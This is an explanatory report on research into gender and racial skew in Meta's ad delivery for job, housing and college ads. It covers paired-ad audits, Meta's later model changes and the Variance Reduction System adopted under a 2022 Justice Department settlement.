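They then ran 25 ads at once: ten with visible pictures, ten with the transparent copies and five with truly blank images. All 25 used the same headline, text, link and bidding strategy. On the phone lists, the ads with masculine pictures reached audiences about 43% male, compared with 39% for the feminine ones. Among all US users, the figures were 58% and 44%. In both tests, the gap between the transparent masculine and feminine pictures was statistically significant, and they could not distinguish the delivery of the transparent copies from that of the visible originals.

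Users could not see the hidden picture in the transparent ads, so their reactions to the ads cannot have caused all of the skew. Some automated process must have used the image file when choosing who would see the ad. Users' reactions could still widen a skew while an ad is running, and the software had presumably learned from earlier users' behaviour which pictures to match with which people. How it analysed the images is unknown. It may even have used the nearly white version, which could retain enough detail for a computer.

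### Jobs and houses

For race, the researchers began with three low-stakes ads for lists of the year's best albums, all targeted at audience C. The people shown the ad for a general top 30 were 45% white, compared with 80% for country music and 13% for hip-hop. If tastes in music differ as much as the stereotypes suggest, Facebook was showing ads to the people likely to be interested in them, as it promises.

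They then advertised eleven kinds of job, from doctor and lawyer to janitor and taxi driver, linking each ad to real listings. Each job had five ads, four showing a worker (a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman) and one showing no people. All 55 ads ran at the same time for 24 hours, with the same audience and bidding strategy.

The audience for the lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Janitor ads reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. With so many comparisons, some differences would look significant by chance, so the researchers combined the five versions of each job's ad, compared every pair of jobs, and divided the usual 1% significance threshold by 55, the number of comparisons. Most of the differences remained significant.

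The gender results are firmer than the racial results because Facebook reports gender directly. The racial results depend on audience C, in which all white voters come from one set of regions and all Black voters from the other. If forestry jobs interest people around Wilmington more than people around Charlotte, some of the lumber ads' 72% reflects location rather than race. Only a very strong local preference could account for all of it, but the design can't separate the effects of location and race.

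The housing ads avoided this problem by running on both audiences A and B. They offered cheap and luxury homes to rent or buy, and ran for 12 hours alongside a plain ad that linked to Google. The audience was about 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses to buy, with little difference by gender. Black users made up over 70% of the plain ad's audience, roughly the same share as for luxury rentals, even though the researchers had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters. One group may have had more active Facebook accounts, or used the site more at those hours. The luxury rental ads were therefore not skewed compared with a neutral ad, but the ads for cheap houses were skewed towards white users. A reader who saw only the luxury figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

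### What an audit of the targeting would have found

The exact make-up of the eligible audience is uncertain, so the safest measure compares two ads. The lumber ads reached 90 men for every 10 women, a ratio of 9. The supermarket ads reached 15 men for every 85 women, a ratio of about 0.18. The first ratio is 51 times the second. The mix of men and women eligible to see the ads was the same for both, so it cancels out. An auditor who did the same calculation with the people eligible, rather than the people reached, would have got 1.0 every time.

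| Ads compared | Group | Share of each audience | Ratio among people eligible | Ratio among people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest budgets | Men | Over 55%, under 45% | 1.0 | At least 1.5 |
| Bodybuilding and cosmetics | Men | Over 75%, under 10% | 1.0 | At least 27 |
| Masculine and feminine pictures, all US users | Men | 58%, 44% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Country and hip-hop albums | White users | 80%, 13% | 1.0 | 27 |
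| Lumber and supermarket jobs | Men | 90%, 15% | 1.0 | 51 |
| Lumber and taxi jobs | White users | 72%, 25% | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Cheap houses and luxury rentals | White users | 49%, 27% | 1.0 | 2.6 |

An employer that looked beyond its targeting to Facebook's reports could have noticed part of the skew. The reports would have shown a lumber company that nine in ten of the people it reached were men, but not the racial makeup of that audience or whether the ad's content, the budget or rival bids had caused the imbalance.

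Ali and colleagues point out that someone who wants to see ads meant for a different readership can buy a different magazine. But a Facebook user cannot look up the ads the platform has withheld, or control its prediction that they are not interested in lumber work.

In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. These limits don't restrict how the platform delivers ads, and they may even give delivery more influence, because a broader audience leaves the platform more people to choose among. In the picture tests, the gap between masculine and feminine images grew from about 4 percentage points on the phone lists to 14 among all US users.

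### How far the results go

The figures measure particular ads on Facebook in 2019. Ali and colleagues stress that their lumber ads reached mostly white men, but that other lumber ads might not. The race tests covered only registered voters in North Carolina who had identified themselves as Black or white. These voters make up 93% of the state's voter file, but the tests left out Asian and most Hispanic users, so nobody measured whether delivery to them was skewed. The gender tests left out the roughly 1% of users whom Facebook listed as neither male nor female.

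The job and housing ads were also set to optimize for clicks, which is a common choice. An employer that optimized only for reach might have seen a smaller skew. Some skew would probably have remained, because the ads with transparent pictures used the reach objective and their delivery was still skewed.

The study's most important gap is that it had no way of separating a stereotype from the possibility that more men than women may be qualified for lumber work. Later researchers addressed this by pairing ads for jobs with similar requirements. Ali and colleagues use the word "skew" and leave it to lawyers to decide when a skew is unlawful discrimination.

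### What later tests found

Two members of the 2019 team returned to the role of pictures in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022). The researchers extended the race method to voter records from more than one state and varied only the person in the ad. A job ad picturing a white person reached an audience that was 56% white, while an otherwise similar ad picturing a Black person reached one that was 29% white. Because photographs also differ in clothing, expression and much else, the researchers generated artificial faces of the same "person" with only the age, gender or race changed. On average, 81% of the users reached by ads with Black adult faces were Black, compared with 50% for ads with white adult faces. When the researchers put the artificial faces into realistic job ads, the skew was smaller but still significant.

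An employer might well choose a picture of a Black worker to show that Black applicants are welcome. On this evidence, the choice also changes who sees the ad, so a company that uses only one picture may reach fewer people who do not resemble the person in it.

The largest body of more recent evidence comes mainly from Meta's own staff. Advertisers often run "A/B tests", in which Meta divides users at random between two or more versions of a campaign, but the delivery system still decides who in each group sees the ad. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 such tests from March to June 2025. It compared the people who saw each version on gender, age and other traits, and on 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize a user for ad ranking. In 22% of the comparisons, the averages differed by more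 than a fifth of a standard deviation, which for gender is about ten percentage points.

Many of these advertisers had changed the targeting or budget between versions, but the imbalance persisted in 46,912 tests where the versions had the same audience, budget, bids and goal. It exceeded the threshold in 14.4% of comparisons when advertisers wanted sales or similar actions, compared with 5.1% when they wanted awareness. Burtch and colleagues regard this as the system working as designed, since advertisers want to know how each version will perform with the audience it would get.

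They also found conditions under which the imbalance seemed to disappear. Twenty past tests that paired an awareness goal with a single still image, identical settings and roughly one view per person showed no significant imbalance. Neither did a new test of five ads, designed for this purpose, with 1.8 million impressions. That test also fixed where on Facebook the ads appeared. These results are hard to reconcile with those from 2019, when transparent pictures produced a skew under a similar objective. The cap on views and the fixed position may explain the difference, or the pictures may have differed less in appeal, or Meta may have changed the system in between. Very few advertisers use such settings, and the study did not examine race or analyze job ads separately.

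Imana and colleagues measured race when they reused the North Carolina method to evaluate a repair Meta had made. With the repair switched off, the audience's racial mix differed from their estimate of the eligible mix by more than 10 percentage points in all 18 tests.

### Meta's system in late 2026

Meta has since rebuilt much of its ad ranking. Meta (2025) introduced GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), a large model that improves the company's other ad-ranking models. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), published in October 2026, describes the next version. One central model now predicts clicks and conversions across all parts of Meta's apps and all advertising objectives, each of which previously had its own prediction system. It is too large and slow to run every time someone opens an app, so it passes what it has learned to the smaller models that serve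 the ads. It also uses a longer history of each user's behaviour. Meta (2026) explained in August that modelling the sequence of a user's actions is a core part of GEM.

Li and colleagues credit GEM with 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click rate. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, an article for the trade site PPC Land, that Li and colleagues give no baseline, period or method for those gains. They also do not report whether men and women, or Black and white users, now see different ads than before.

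The skew could have grown or shrunk. A model with more data about each person can rely less on what similar people did, which might weaken stereotypes. But it also optimizes more effectively for clicks and conversions, and those goals were associated with greater imbalance in Burtch and colleagues' data. An association that the model learns on Instagram could now affect job ads on Facebook too. GEM is also upstream of the smaller models, so an audit of one of those would not examine GEM's contribution.

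Meta's software can now also alter the ads. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a page for developers, lists a feature introduced in June that turns a still image into a short animation, and others that adjust a video's colours or extend its frame. Advertisers can turn each feature on or off for an individual ad, but some have found changes they did not ask for. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that the bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made, after an account update had turned on a generative feature.

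In 2019 the picture affected delivery more than any other part of the ad. If that is still true, an automatic edit to a job ad could change who sees it as well as how it looks, and the employer might notice neither change. This is an inference, since no published test has measured the effect. A researcher comparing paired ads today would need to switch off automatic edits and check what users saw, because otherwise the ads might differ in unintended ways.

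Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 experiments on the 2026 system. The tests by Burtch and colleagues predate its latest version. A more recent study, *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), found a consistent skew towards users labelled male in a US state agency's campaign for people starting businesses, but those ads ran on Google Search. Repeating the race tests on Facebook would also take some redesign, because on June 22, 2026, Meta switched its delivery reports from Nielsen's media regions to markets defined by Comscore, another ratings company. The method should work with any regions that Meta reports, but researchers would have to divide North Carolina's voters again along the new boundaries.

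## Job and college ads matched on qualifications

Facebook could accept every figure from the 2019 experiments and still deny that its system discriminates. More men than women may be qualified for lumber work, or may want it, in which case an ad that mostly reaches men is going to the right people. ProPublica described an ad for truck drivers that Dolese, a concrete company, ran through a Facebook portal that doesn't allow targeting by gender. More than 20,000 people saw the ad, and 87% of them were men, although the company said it would take all the women it could get. Most of its existing drivers are men too. The results of one ad aren't enough to tell whether fewer women had the right licence, fewer wanted the job, or Facebook failed to show the ad to women who would have applied.

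Differences in qualifications could also be a legal defence. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) read Title VII as allowing advertisers to prefer people who meet a job's genuine requirements, though they think it is unclear whether the law covers ad platforms. They expected platforms to use this defence, so they designed a test that would rule it out.

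### One job, two employers

The test extends the paired-ad method used in 2019. Each pair advertises the same kind of job at two employers, one of which has, or probably has, a larger share of women on its staff. Because the requirements are similar, a person who qualifies for one job should qualify for the other. A platform that considered only qualifications would therefore show both ads to the same mix of men and women. But if a platform bases its predictions on data about who has dealt with each employer in the past, it will show each ad more often to people who resemble that employer's existing staff.

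Imana and colleagues chose three pairs:

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver, North Carolina | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer, San Francisco area | Nvidia (19% of all employees) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate, North Carolina | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery stores) |

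Some of these figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, and the sales figures describe whole industries rather than the two companies. This matters little because the test depends only on which employer has more women.

In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a different audience each time. Each ad had gender-neutral text and images, linked to a real opening, and ran for up to a day on a $50 budget. Most employers want applicants, so the researchers chose the "conversion" objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to act on the ad.

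The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained roughly equal numbers of men and women. Each list had between 790,000 and 955,000 names, and LinkedIn matched about 12% of them to accounts. Unlike Facebook, LinkedIn reports the counties of the people who see an ad but not their gender, so the researchers adapted the location method that Ali and colleagues had used for race. They took only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, and swapped the halves for some of the lists.

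To decide whether a difference between two ads was larger than chance would produce, they used a standard test:

**Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among the n₁ and n₂ impressions of the two ads, and s is the share of women in both combined. A difference is significant at the 95% level if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In one LinkedIn run, women accounted for 233 of the 474 impressions with a known county for the Domino's ad (49.2%) and 232 of the 426 for the Instacart ad (54.5%). Z is about 1.6, so the gap could be due to chance.

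### Facebook and LinkedIn compared

On Facebook, all nine runs produced a significant gender skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. The Instacart, Netflix and Reeds ads reached a larger share of women than the ads paired with them. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs produced no significant skew.

| Job | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
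| Delivery driver | 3 of 3 runs skewed | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The one LinkedIn exception was only just significant. The paper is inconsistent about the direction: it calls the result the opposite of what the researchers expected, but describes it as more women for the jewellery ad, which is what they expected. Either way, the result may be due to chance, because nine tests at the 95% level carry more than a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

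The contrast between the platforms is less clear than the table suggests, because LinkedIn's samples were smaller. Every ad received at least 340 impressions and many received several thousand, but LinkedIn's sales ads received only 349 to 521. LinkedIn also withholds a county's data if two or fewer people there saw the ad. In the runs the paper breaks down, this left the gender unknown for 31% to 44% of impressions. In the Domino's example above, the gap would have had to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant.

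The Facebook sales ads, by comparison, had Z scores of 11 or more. For two ads with 3,000 impressions each and a roughly even gender mix, a Z score of 11 would mean a gap of about 14 percentage points. LinkedIn may well have had a modest skew that the test missed, but probably not one that large.

The 2021 study counted impressions instead of people on both platforms. The Z-test assumes independent observations, so showing an ad to the same person more than once makes a result look more certain than it is. However, Z-scores of 11 could be considerably overstated and still be significant, and the Facebook skew appeared in three separate audiences for every job.

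Some pairs are better matched than others. Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 experiments but not on this study, conceded in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) that selling cars and selling jewellery might take different qualifications, but he considered the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries negligible. The driver ads are therefore the best evidence, and they were skewed in all three conversion runs.

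Facebook might also reply that the skew results from the employer's choice of the conversion objective. If women are more likely to act on one ad and men on the other, a platform told to find people who will act will show the first ad to more women and the second to more men. The researchers therefore reran the Facebook pairs with the "reach" objective, under which the platform tries only to reach as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed but mostly remained significant, so the conversion objective seems to increase the skew without accounting for all of it.

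### Colleges that look alike in an ad

The same team later applied the approach to race and higher education. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired for-profit college ads with public college ads. By then Meta had begun to adjust its delivery of housing, job and credit ads, but not education ads.

Black students make up 25% of the student body at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. The researchers wanted to know whether Meta would reproduce that difference when two colleges offered much the same thing. They looked for four-year colleges that admitted about half of their applicants or more and offered part-time online degrees, so that neither academic record nor distance would matter much. Each college also needed at least 5,000 students and an active advertising presence on Meta, so that the platform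 would have enough data to have formed an association. Three for-profit colleges and nine public ones qualified. The researchers ranked the for-profit colleges by how far Black students outnumbered white students and the public colleges by how far white students outnumbered Black students, then paired colleges from the two lists.

The researchers ran each ad for 24 hours with a budget of $50, between April 2023 and April 2024. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. The researchers again inferred race from location, but this time they counted people reached instead of impressions. They ran every test twice, swapping the locations of Black and white voters the second time.

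The first set of ads was neutral. Each showed a campus or a logo, and the headlines were identical except for the college's name. The second set was realistic, using ads that the colleges had run and that showed a student's face. The for-profit colleges had shown Black people more often than white people in their ads, while the public colleges had shown white people more often, so the researchers chose one typical ad for each college.

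The table gives the Black share of the for-profit ad's audience minus the Black share of the public ad's audience, for the original and swapped locations:

| For-profit college (Black students) | Public college (Black students) | Gap, neutral ads | Gap, realistic ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University (79%) | Colorado State University (7%) | 6 and 7 points | 10 and 11 points |
| American InterContinental University (29%) | Fort Hays State University (2%) | 3 and 2 points | 12 and 13 points |
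| Monroe College (42%) | Arizona State University (7%) | 4 and 5 points | 9 and 12 points |

All the gaps were in the same direction, and all but the 2-point gap were statistically significant. The results held after correction for multiple tests.

The neutral ads are better evidence of what Meta's system associates with the colleges themselves, because in the realistic ads both the college and the face differ. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that a Black face raises the Black share of an ad's audience, which is probably why the gap for American InterContinental rose from 2 or 3 points to 12 or 13 in the realistic ads. But the realistic ads are closer to what users see, and the colleges' choice of pictures and Meta's response to them seem to shift the audience's racial makeup in the same direction.

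In a further test, the researchers ran realistic ads for the same three public colleges and for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, private universities whose marketing or recruitment had previously drawn legal scrutiny. DeVry's ad reached an audience about 8 percentage points more Black than the ad for its paired public college did (52% against 44% in one run). Grand Canyon's gap was about 5 points, and Keiser's gap of 1 or 2 points was not significant.

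These gaps are much smaller than the 2019 ones. By the same calculation as before, the ratio between the DeVry and Colorado State audiences is about 1.4, compared with 7.7 for the lumber and taxi ads. Smaller gaps are roughly what one would expect when two ads make nearly the same offer.

### Equal exposure to unequal colleges

The concern with college ads is that Black users see more ads for colleges that may serve them worse, whereas with job ads it is usually that a group sees too few of them. Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white users each see one college ad. A for-profit college's ad goes to 540 of the Black users and 460 of the white users, and everyone else sees a public college's ad. Black users then make up 54% of the for-profit ad's audience and 46% of the public ad's, the same 8-point gap as for DeVry.

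Both groups saw the same number of college ads, so an auditor who counted education ads as one category would report a Black-to-white exposure ratio of 1.0. For the public college alone, the ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.54, or 0.85, which still passes the four-fifths benchmark.

The difference matters because for-profit students default on their loans more often, and have lower earnings and employment, than comparable students elsewhere, according to research cited by Imana and colleagues. Someone who enrols after seeing only the for-profit ad may never learn that a public college offered a similar online degree with similarly open admission. The study by Imana and colleagues later became the basis of a lawsuit against Meta.

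How much harm this does is unknown, because nobody measured whether the ads changed where people enrolled, and averages for the for-profit sector don't show whether a particular college is a bad choice for a particular student. A gap of a few points on one ad is small, but colleges advertise continuously. If the gap persists across many campaigns, it could affect which colleges people have heard of by the time they apply.

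### What matching leaves open

Two jobs can require the same skills and still appeal to different people. Women may know Instacart better as customers, for example, or may have heard about it from friends who drive for it. The 2024 study faced a similar problem because family ties and a college's reputation can affect who is interested in its ads. The study reduced this problem by avoiding elite colleges and advertising in a state where none of the colleges was based, but could not eliminate it. Matching on qualifications therefore leaves part of the original objection unanswered, because groups may still differ in their interest in the ads.

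Competition from other advertisers could also explain a difference between paired ads. Imana and colleagues rule this out because both ads face the same rival bids, but the same bids can affect two ads differently. If rival ads are worth 20 cents for men and 24 cents for women, and Facebook values the Instacart ad at 25 cents and the Domino's ad at 22 cents for both groups, Instacart wins both groups and Domino's wins only the men, even though Facebook has made no distinction by gender. In the 2019 budget test, the same ad similarly reached a larger share of men when its budget was small. For competition to explain the 2021 results, the employer with more women would need to have had the stronger ad in all three pairs. That would be a coincidence, though not a very unlikely one with only three pairs.

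The design also cannot detect a skew that the two ads share. If Facebook had shown both driver jobs to audiences that were 80% male, the test would have found no difference between them, even if half of the qualified people online were women. Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM ad had a similar skew, which they attributed to the price of reaching women. Matched ads can therefore show no difference, as most of LinkedIn's did, even when exposure is unequal overall.

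The education ads all used the "traffic" objective, which favours people likely to click. Nobody has tested whether the gap between colleges would shrink under "reach", as the gaps between employers did. A college that chooses "traffic" is partly responsible for the results, but it does not decide how Meta predicts who will click.

### Whether predicted interest justifies a skew

In 2021, a Facebook spokesperson defended the company by telling MIT Technology Review that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". This defense has some merit. A woman who sees the Instacart job instead of the Domino's job has still seen a delivery job. If she spent the previous week reading about grocery delivery, the choice of ad reflects something she did.

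Korolova replied, in remarks published by the German broadcaster DW, that users have not said what interests them and that Facebook decides for them whether they are likely to engage. A woman who would happily deliver pizza may not be shown the ad because women before her did not respond to similar ones.

Past interest in colleges may itself result from past marketing. Critics have accused for-profit colleges of disproportionately targeting racial minorities. If Black users responded more often because recruiters pursued them more, a system trained on those responses would keep showing them the ads more often, even after recruiters stopped targeting them. Imana and colleagues propose this as the likely mechanism, though they could not observe it.

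Korolova accepted in The Intercept (2021) that users' past behaviour might explain the skew in the job ads. But she argued that this would not excuse the skew if the advertiser had asked for a broad audience, because Facebook would then be putting its own long-term business interests ahead of the advertiser's wishes. The "reach" results support her, since an employer that asks for as many people as possible has not asked the platform to guess who would like the job.

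The defence that ad delivery reflects people's interests is strongest when the advertiser has asked for clicks and the prediction reflects a person's own recent actions. It is much weaker when the prediction reflects what other people of the same sex or race have done, and an auditor can't tell from group totals which is the case.

### Finding the cause from outside

A paired test measures a platform's whole delivery process at once, so it can detect a skew that arises at any stage but can't show which stage caused it. Facebook might have dropped the Domino's ad for many women at the retrieval step, predicted fewer clicks from them, given the ad a lower quality score or bid less on the employer's behalf. Any of these could produce the same audience. An engineer who audited only the click model might find its predictions equally accurate for men and women and approve it, while the two driver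 ads continued to reach different people.

Outside researchers can sometimes get further. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested China's four largest job boards using male and female worker profiles that were otherwise identical, which rules out differences in qualifications more completely than matching employers can. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience, and their ads contained slightly more stereotypically feminine language, such as requests for patience or beauty. Zhang and Kuhn traced these small gaps mainly to software that matched the content of job ads with the gender declared on new workers' résumés.

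That approach is harder to use on Facebook. Creating accounts takes a lot of work, and most platforms forbid it, so Imana and colleagues worked as ordinary advertisers and saw only totals. Even so, the 2021 study took several months and cost nearly $5,000. In 2024 they called for platforms to give independent researchers access to their algorithms' outputs, while protecting users' privacy. If those outputs included the predicted action rates and quality scores for the Domino's and Instacart ads, an auditor could check whether the gap between men and women existed before the auction.

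## Two repairs to Meta's ad system and what each left out

Meta has changed its ad system twice to settle lawsuits over discrimination. The first change, agreed in 2019, removed demographic information from a targeting tool. The second has adjusted ad delivery since 2023 so that the people who see an ad look more like the people eligible to see it. Outside researchers found that the first change made little difference. They found that the second met the government's requirements for housing ads, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money.

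### Similar audiences without demographic inputs

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook over housing ads in March 2018 and settled a year later. The settlement covered Lookalike Audiences, a tool that let an advertiser upload a list of people, such as its customers, and have Facebook find other users with "common qualities". An advertiser that uploaded a mostly male list was likely to get a mostly male audience.

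For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced Lookalike Audiences with a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences. The new tool could still use a person's country, region, profession and field of study. It could no longer use age, gender, ZIP code, school, relationship status, religious or political views, or the "interested in" profile field.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the new tool produced less skewed audiences. They took lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, ranging from all women to all men, and had Facebook build one audience from each list with the old tool and one with the new. They then showed every audience the same plain ad for Google's search page. With the all-female list, 96.1% of the people the ad reached were women under the old tool and 91.2% under the new one. With the all-male list, over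 99% were men under the old tool and over 95% under the new one. Under both tools, lists drawn from a single age group also produced audiences similar in age to the people on the list.

The researchers inferred an audience's racial makeup from Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. In their example, a list of 900,000 white voters in North Carolina had an estimated daily reach of 81,000 people. A Lookalike audience had a reach of 397,000, which fell to 360,000 when they excluded everyone on that list. The Lookalike audience therefore included about 37,000 of the 81,000, or 46%. The researchers did the same with a list of 900,000 Black voters and compared the two percentages.

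| Source list | Tool | Share of the Black list included | Share of the white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The racial gap was no narrower with the new tool in this test, though it shrank slightly when the researchers repeated the test with 20 other lists for each race. The evidence on race is only suggestive, because most people in these audiences were on neither of the large lists and their race is unknown.

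The problem with the tool is that much of what people do online correlates with their gender, age and race. Software that combines many such signals to find people who resemble a list of men will mostly find men, whether or not it has a gender field. No single signal has to predict gender well, because several weak ones can predict it well together. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of building the tool wrongly.

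An employer that wanted applicants like its current staff could easily have assumed, wrongly, that a tool without demographic inputs was safe. The researchers simulated such an employer with Facebook's own workforce. They generated more than 12 million possible @fb.com addresses, about 11,000 of which Facebook matched to users, and built a Special Ad audience from the matches. When they ran a generic job ad for that audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

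Ad delivery then added its own skew. When the researchers used the audience built from random numbers, the people reached by an ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, and those reached by an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. According to Claims Journal (2022), the Justice Department said the 2019 settlement had not addressed the delivery of ads by machine learning.

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule based on the same idea as the repair. It would have protected companies from some disparate-impact claims if their models were predictive and did not rely on protected traits or close substitutes for them. Sapiezynski and colleagues saw their results as evidence against that approach, since a model can meet a rule about its inputs and still produce a very skewed audience.

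### How the 2022 settlement defines a skew

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed a settlement with the complaint. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year and to build a Variance Reduction System for ad delivery. The whole agreement would have lapsed if the two sides had failed to agree on numerical targets for the system.

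"Variance" here has nothing to do with the statistical term. It is the difference between an ad's eligible audience and its actual audience, which Meta calculates separately for gender and for race. Under U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), each eligible person counts in proportion to the number of ads they received on Meta in the past 30 days. Imana and colleagues set out the calculation:

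**eligible ratio of a group = ads of any kind shown to the group's eligible members in the past 30 days ÷ ads of any kind shown to all eligible people in that time**

**delivery ratio of a group = this ad's impressions in the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions**

**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible for an apartment ad. Over the past month, each woman received 300 ads and each man 200. Women therefore received 300,000 of the 500,000 ads, so the eligible ratios are 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. The apartment ad gets 1,000 impressions, 450 among women and 550 among men, so its delivery ratios are 0.45 and 0.55. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15%. To remove it, Meta would have to move 150 of the 1,000 impressions from men to women.

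In this example, equal numbers of men and women are eligible, but the target is 60% women because women received more ads. The weighting has a practical reason, since a platform can show an ad only to people who use it. But if a group received few ads because other advertisers were not interested in it, its share of the target would also be smaller. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, recommends goals that do not depend on earlier ad delivery.

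The calculation also takes the advertiser's targeting as given. Timmaraju and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that Meta already restricts targeting for such ads, the ranking software doesn't influence who is eligible, and advertisers still get a relevant audience. But if an employer had used a Special Ad audience that was 88% male, and the men and women in it received ads at the same rate, the system would have aimed for 88% men. Meta therefore had to end that tool for housing ads for the new repair to have much effect. Advertisers can still upload their own lists of people, as Imana and colleagues did in their tests, and a skewed list would produce a skewed target.

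### Changing the bid while the ad runs

The Variance Reduction System changes how much an ad bids in the auction. After enough people have seen a housing ad, Meta compares the ad's delivery ratios with its eligible ratios. Each time the ad could then be shown to a user, the system may multiply the advertiser's bid for that user, which changes the ad's chance of winning.

Maria missed the warehouse job because the ad was worth 15 cents in her auction and a rival ad was worth 20. Ten of the 15 cents came from the bid and her predicted chance of clicking, and 5 from the quality score. Doubling the 10 cents would raise the total to 25, and Maria would see the job. Meta could also apply a multiplier of 0.5 for Daniel, whose total was 25 cents, 20 of them from the bid and his predicted chance of clicking. His total would drop to 15 cents, and he would see the rival ad. Either change narrows the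 gap between men and women, but only raising Maria's total shows the job to someone who would have missed it.

The software does not receive a user's gender or race. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user, which Meta's engineers trained on clicks without demographic inputs, and the latest measurements of which groups the ad has underserved. One model predicts whether showing the ad to this user would reduce the imbalance in who sees it by gender, and another makes the same prediction for race. The system raises the bid only if both models predict an improvement. The repair therefore depends on the same kind of correlation that made the first one fail, since a user's behaviour reveals enough about gender and race for the models to push delivery in roughly the right direction.

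Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, using census statistics. It also adds random noise to the counts, which makes it harder to infer anything about an individual but makes the measurements less exact.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions for two weeks. One could only raise bids. The other could also lower them, and did so whenever the models did not favour an increase. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, the table shows how far each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%:

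| Version | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

The version that could lower bids was clearly better at reducing variance. It was also much more effective at withholding an ad than at getting one shown. Meta's engineers set the upward multiplier high enough to have put a housing ad at the top of about 40% of past auctions, and the downward multiplier low enough to have put it at the bottom of about 85%.

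Meta (2023) described the goal as reducing variance across groups "no matter the cause of that variance". This approach has an advantage over removing inputs because the system can respond to a skew without Meta having to find out whether it comes from predicted clicks, rival bids or a small budget. Meta also acknowledged that ads with few impressions give the system little opportunity to correct itself, that measurements arrive late, and that a system pursuing several goals at once is unlikely to achieve all of them perfectly.

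Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023. By late October, Meta had voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads, according to the company's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

### The targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement does not limit the variance of every ad. Its targets are for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below 5% or 10%. The targets rose in stages during 2023 and then stayed at the levels below. The results come from two reports by Guidehouse, a consulting firm that served as the outside reviewer:

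| Variance | Target, 300+ impressions | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 | Target, over 1,000 impressions | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

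Meta met every target, although the margin for race was thin in early 2024.

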